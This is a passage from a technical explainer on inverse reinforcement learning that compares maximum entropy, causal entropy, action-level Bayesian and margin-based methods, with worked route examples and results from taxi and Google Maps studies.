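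A higher α reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. At α = 5, path 1 is again the most likely, at 38.7% compared with 37.8% for path 3. But path 2 is at only 23.5%, even though it has the same reward as path 3.

Label bias also distorts the rewards that an observer infers. If a driver uses the three paths equally often, the action-level model with α = 1 gives path 3 a reward 0.69 lower than the others. MaxEnt gives all three the same reward, which is correct if the driver compares whole routes. But if the driver tosses a coin at each junction, the frequencies are 25, 25 and 50%, and MaxEnt wrongly gives path 3 a reward 0.69 higher than the others. Which model is better therefore depends on how people choose.

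### Near-copies of the same route

MaxEnt has the opposite problem when several paths are almost the same. Suppose a mapmaker splits route H into two nearly identical versions because the highway has two parallel slip roads. With the weights from the ten trips, the two versions have a combined share of 71.3%, up from 55.4% for H alone, even though nothing relevant to the driver's choice has changed.

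In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) trace this problem to older work on choice in psychology and economics, where adding a duplicate of one option takes too much probability from the others. In their example, a person can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, and both paths are equally good, so the exponential model gives each 50%. If the designer adds two more paths on the right, the left path's probability falls to 25%.

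Bobu and colleagues tested a similar case on 80 people recruited online, three of whom failed an attention check. One group chose between a left and a right path, and 47.5% went left. Another group had two more paths on the right, similar to the first, and 41% went left. The exponential model had predicted 23%, significantly different from the observed 41%. Their own model, LESS, reduces a path's probability when many others have similar features. It predicted 47.5%, which was consistent with the data. The second group had only 37 people, too few to tell whether the extra paths had a small effect or none.

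An action-level model would also have predicted 47.5% if all the paths on the right began with the same action. Its 25–25–50 split is label bias when paths 1 and 2 are different routes, but reasonable when they are nearly identical. MaxEnt always counts the two paths as separate options, and the action-level model groups them by where they branch, so neither accounts for how similar they are.

### When actions have uncertain outcomes

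The derivation of MaxEnt assumes that the demonstrator controls the path completely. When luck also plays a part, the 2008 method imagines that chance settles the outcome of every possible action in advance. For each set of outcomes the MDP has no randomness left, so the exponential rule applies, and the method averages over the sets. That average is generally too hard to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has little effect on behaviour and that Z is the same for every set, which gives

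P(y) ≈ exp(θ·f(y)) / Z × the product of the transition probabilities along y

This can give reckless choices too much probability. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) give an example in which a safe path always reaches a goal worth 1, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Without discounting, the safe path has weight e, the successful shortcut has weight e/2, and the failed shortcut has almost none. The formula therefore gives the shortcut a probability of one third, although its expected reward is −49.5. Even the exact average gives it a quarter, because it assumes the demonstrator knows beforehand whether the shortcut will work.

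Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. Their method still matches the feature averages, but it maximises the causal entropy, which adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions so far. A choice can no longer depend on an outcome that the demonstrator hasn't seen. The solution works backwards from the end:

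Q_soft(s, a) = θ·f(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_soft(s′)

V_soft(s) = log Σ exp(Q_soft(s, a))

P(a | s) = exp(Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s))

In effect, the 2008 recursion averages Z over the possible next states and then takes the logarithm, so an excellent outcome can outweigh a terrible one. The 2010 recursion averages the logarithms instead. In the shortcut example, this gives the safe path a value of 1 and the shortcut a value of −49.5, so the probability of taking the shortcut is practically zero.

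These equations also show how close the method is to Bayesian IRL, since both model the demonstrator as choosing actions with probability proportional to the exponential of a value. Bayesian IRL uses Q*, which is calculated as if the demonstrator will act optimally after the current action. Q_soft is calculated as if the demonstrator will keep making the same kinds of errors, and it counts all the paths that remain open. Gleave and Toyer prove that when outcomes are certain, the 2010 method gives exactly the same path distribution as the 2008 method.

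In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020) derive the older formula without the assumption about Z, as the distribution that matches the features while staying closest to the MDP's own transition probabilities. They also found that the published backward and forward passes compute the required state frequencies only approximately, which Ziebart confirmed to them, and their exact version learned better rewards. But their derivation doesn't remove the problem with the shortcut, because the closest distribution can still make lucky outcomes more likely than they are in the MDP.

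Ziebart and colleagues compared the two treatments on simulated pursuit games with three agents, whose moves sometimes failed. The causal version consistently predicted the agents' actions better. Unlike the older treatment, it is also guaranteed to have the smallest worst-case error, measured by the log-probability of the actions, among all predictors that use only what has happened so far. Researchers still use causal entropy. For example, *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games with very large numbers of players.

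## Which method did better in tests, and which errors does MaxEnt miss?

In 2008, MaxEnt predicted taxi routes better than maximum margin planning and Bayesian IRL's action-level model. In a much larger test on Google Maps data, MaxEnt did no better than the action-level model. Both models treat mistakes as random, and as less likely the more reward they lose. Neither can account for a demonstrator who keeps making the same mistake or acts on a false belief.

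### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues collected 12 weeks of GPS records from 25 Yellow Cab drivers, who covered more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. They matched the records to a road map and divided them into about 13,000 trips, then discarded the roughly 30% that were too short or too noisy, or that went in circles. They trained the models on a fifth of the remaining trips, about 1,850, and tested them on the other 7,403.

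The map had over 300,000 road segments, which served as the states, and 900,000 transitions between them, which served as the actions. The 22 features counted the miles driven on each type of road, at each level of speed and on each number of lanes, as well as turns of each kind. All the trips shared one set of weights, so the reward describes the drivers as a group. Each model received the start and destination of a test trip and predicted the route:

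| Model | Average overlap with the real route | Trips with at least 90% overlap | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | none |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | none |
| Action-level, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-level, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% | none |
| MaxEnt | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

MaxEnt's lead was statistically significant on every measure, but its lead over the best action-level result was small. MaxEnt reached 90% overlap on about 165 more of the 7,403 trips. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe MaxEnt as correctly predicting nearly 80% of paths. That figure is the average overlap, and only 53% of predictions reached 90% overlap.

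The action-level model has two rows because its route can be either its most likely path or the highest-reward path under its learned weights. Label bias affects only the first. Using the second closes 0.44 points of MaxEnt's 1.49-point lead in overlap, so most of that lead must come from having learned different weights.

The gap in log-probability means that MaxEnt gave a typical route about 2.9 times as much probability as the action-level model did. Maximum margin planning has no entry because it doesn't produce probabilities. Some of the gap may arise because Ziebart and colleagues, to save time, trained MaxEnt on a limited set of reasonably good paths, and leaving out bad paths raises the probability of the others.

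Ziebart and colleagues tested their own method and didn't compare it with Ng and Russell's algorithms or Abbeel and Ng's. They also couldn't check the learned reward, because nobody knows a taxi driver's true reward.

### Simulated agents with known rewards

Choi and Kim could check the reward because they used simulations. They also showed that several methods amount to finding the most probable reward in a Bayesian model:

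P(R | behaviour) ∝ exp(β f(behaviour, R)) × P(R)

Here f measures how well the reward R fits the behaviour, β scales that measure, and P(R) is the prior. The methods differ in f and in the prior:

- For Ng and Russell's trajectory-based algorithm, f is the demonstrator's value minus the best possible value, and the prior is uniform.
- For maximum margin planning without its loss, f uses the same shortfall, either as it is or squared. The prior is Gaussian, which favours small weights.
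- For MaxEnt, f is the log-probability of the demonstrated paths, and the prior is uniform.

In the ten-trip example, where d is the highway's advantage, the driver falls short of the best possible value by 0.3d if d is positive and by 0.7|d| if d is negative. The first two versions of f are therefore best at d = 0, which misses the driver's preference for highways. Maximum margin planning found an advantage of 1 earlier only because of its loss term, which this scheme leaves out.

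The main experiments used grids with 24 or 32 squares on each side, divided into regions with one weight each. The expert followed an optimal policy, and each method learned from ten runs of 50 steps. In the smallest problem, with 36 weights, the value of MaxEnt's policy was 0.33 below the expert's, while that of maximum margin planning's policy was 10.74 below. Choi and Kim attribute maximum margin planning's result to the small amount of training data.

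MaxEnt's weights, however, were at a distance of 6.05 from the true ones, compared with 0.85 for maximum margin planning. Setting every weight to zero would have given a distance of about 1.9. But Choi and Kim had given maximum margin planning and some other methods the true prior, the distribution from which they drew the weights. When they combined MaxEnt's f with that prior, the distance fell to 0.83 and the loss in value to 0.19. A larger distance also doesn't always mean a worse policy, because doubling every weight changes the distance but not the best policy.

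The fairest comparison between MaxEnt and the action-level model uses the same prior for both and takes the most probable reward from each. The action-level model lost less value than MaxEnt in four of the six grid problems with a uniform prior, and in five with the true prior. MaxEnt's 2008 approximation for uncertain outcomes may have worsened its results, since 30% of moves went in a random direction. The expert made no mistakes, so these experiments don't show how well either model handles them.

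### Google Maps

Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, compared the methods on far more data and connected them through a single algorithm. It applies MaxEnt's exponential rule for the first H steps of a route, then assumes that the traveller takes the best path from there. The algorithm reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0 (apart from how it handles the margin), to Bayesian IRL's action-level model when H = 1, and to MaxEnt when H is infinite.

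The whole study used 110 million training routes. Because training on the full road network was so expensive, Barnes and colleagues compared the methods in nine metropolitan areas, including Cairo, Manila and Orlando. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the entire route:

| Method | Cars, linear reward | Two-wheelers, linear reward | Cars, largest reward model | Two-wheelers, largest reward model |
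|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.9% | 46.8% | 52.2% |
| Action-level model | 45.2% | 49.3% | 49.9% | 55.5% |
| MaxEnt | 45.2% | 49.1% | 50.1% | 54.9% |

The largest reward model adds a neural network to a separate weight for every road segment. MaxEnt and the action-level model are nearly tied throughout, and both beat maximum margin planning. With linear rewards, maximum margin planning did slightly worse for cars than a travel-time rule with hand-tuned penalties, which scored 42.7%. The action-level model gave the real car routes a higher average log-probability than MaxEnt did (−3.93 compared with −4.44), whereas MaxEnt did better on this measure in the taxi test.

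A horizon of 10 gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with MaxEnt. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the paths for some distance ahead and approximate beyond that. This is plausible, but the experiment tested only route predictions, not how people plan. The trips also came from people using Google's navigation, so some of their choices may reflect the app's suggestions.

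Newer work hasn't settled which method is better. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026) keeps the action-level likelihood and uses MaxEnt as its baseline. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tested simplified margin and maximum-entropy methods on language models in *Learning from Failures*. They paired outputs from a small model with outputs from a version trained to be less toxic, and inferred a reward that favours the trained version's outputs. The maximum-entropy method classified outputs slightly better by one measure (an F1 score of 0.760 compared with 0.747), while the margin method's reward was slightly closer to the true one. Each example was a single choice between two outputs, so this test can't distinguish path-level from action-level models.

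### Mistakes that repeat

The exponential rule suits a driver who sometimes misses a turn, but not one who is consistently wrong.

Suppose a driver prefers highways but wrongly believes roadworks are causing long delays on route H. In ten trips, the driver takes the local route L nine times and H once. MaxEnt estimates a highway advantage of −3.45, a strong preference for local roads. The action-level model with α = 1 and a uniform prior gives the same answer. A hundred trips in the same proportions would produce the same estimate with more confidence. If the driver then learns that the highway is clear and switches to H, MaxEnt still assigns H a probability of only 2.6%.

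Some apparent mistakes may not be mistakes. Rawat and Rust explain that economists reached the same formula as the 2010 version of MaxEnt by assuming that people always choose the best option. Each option's value includes a random part that only the person choosing can see, such as an errand on the way. If those random parts follow a Gumbel distribution, the choice probabilities an outsider sees follow the exponential formula. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the driver made a mistake or had a reason.

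### Separating goals from irrationality

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot separate what people want from how badly they pursue it. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is whatever turns that reward into behaviour. If a driver always takes L, at least three explanations fit perfectly:

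- The driver likes local roads and plans well.
- The driver likes highways and always picks the worst option.
- The driver doesn't care and takes L out of habit.

The short proof is that for any reward, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. Watching the driver in more towns doesn't necessarily help, because the same three explanations can be extended to each town. Whatever policy an assistant adopts on the driver's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the behaviour.

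Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the habit explanation needs little more. A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases needs much more. Reversing both the planner and the reward adds very little length, so simplicity also can't rule out the driver who always picks the worst option. This part of the argument is less formal, because program length depends on the programming language.

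Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer has to assume something about the planner or the reward that the data can't supply. In MaxEnt and Bayesian IRL, that assumption is the exponential rule. The result shows that behaviour alone can't justify the rule, not that the rule is wrong.

### What the observer can learn if the rule is right

Suppose the exponential rule is exactly true, and the observer has unlimited data and knows α, the discount factor and the transition probabilities. The frequencies of two actions then reveal the difference in their values:

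log(P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)) = α(Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′))

Q is Q* in the action-level model and Q_soft with α = 1 in the 2010 version of MaxEnt. Mistakes are useful here because they help show how much better the best action is than the others, whereas an optimal demonstrator shows only which action is best.

These differences still don't determine a unique reward. Shaping leaves them unchanged, and so does moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that these are the only ambiguities for both models. All the remaining rewards rank every policy the same way in the environment where the observer collected the data.

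Rewards that fit the same behaviour can give different predictions in a new environment. Rawat and Rust give the example of setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the demonstrator takes it. Under the 2010 model, this fits the old behaviour perfectly but can give wrong predictions if the transition probabilities change. They also explain that an observer who sees the same person in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant. Knowing the reward of one action in every state also works, and limiting the reward to a few features can also work. In the ten trips, the observer can learn the highway advantage but not the separate highway and local weights, because all the routes are equally long.

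### What happens if the rule is only roughly right?

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which departures from an assumed model are harmless when data are unlimited. They found that assuming an optimal demonstrator tolerates no departure. The action-level model still finds a reward whose best policies are correct if the demonstrator tries every action and takes the best ones most often. The 2010 version of MaxEnt falls between the two. If the reward has to rank all policies correctly, the action-level model and MaxEnt tolerate only a wrong value for the amount of randomness.

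The three paths from A to B show why MaxEnt is less tolerant. Suppose paths 1 and 2, which share a first action, have equal rewards, and path 3 has a reward 0.2 lower. A demonstrator who follows the action-level rule with α = 1 takes the shared action 55% of the time, so paths 1 and 2 each occur 27.5% of the time and path 3 occurs 45% of the time. MaxEnt then gives path 3 a reward 0.49 higher than the others, which ranks the worst path first. The action-level model ranks path 3 last even if the observer wrongly sets α to 5.

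The action-level model can fail in the same way when the demonstrator follows MaxEnt's rule. If path 3 is better by 0.1, the demonstrator still takes the shared action 64% of the time, so the action-level model ranks path 3 last.

None of the three models is guaranteed to find the correct optimal policies if the observer has the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate expected small errors in these to do little harm. But *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports that when the observer learns a reward in one environment and uses it in another, a related problem, even a slight difference in the transition probabilities can make the learned reward as wrong as possible by the paper's measure. This is a worst case over all possible rewards, and limiting the reward to a few features may exclude it.

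### Adding biases to the model

An observer who suspects a particular bias can include it in the likelihood. For the driver who believes in the roadworks, let b stand for what the driver believes:

P(R, b | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, b) × P(R, b)

A driver who likes local roads and one who prefers highways but expects delays could make the same trips, so choosing between these explanations from the trips alone depends on the prior. Other evidence can distinguish them, such as the driver changing route after passing a sign that the highway is clear.

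Researchers have built several models of this kind. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes work by Evans and colleagues on people who give too much weight to immediate rewards, and by Singh and colleagues on different attitudes to risk. Chan and colleagues tried many biases and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the reward, but these shrink as the model improves. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead, but ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to all of this work, because the choice of bias model is an assumption about the planner.

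Sometimes the reward is obvious enough that researchers can assume it and infer people's beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that servers want to win the game. This let them infer what the servers believed about their chances with each type of serve, and they attributed suboptimal play to distorted beliefs. For most behaviour, though, the reward is unknown. Rawat and Rust see relatively little work on inferring the rewards of people with limited reasoning ability, or on telling whether a poor choice comes from an inability to optimise or from an irrational belief.
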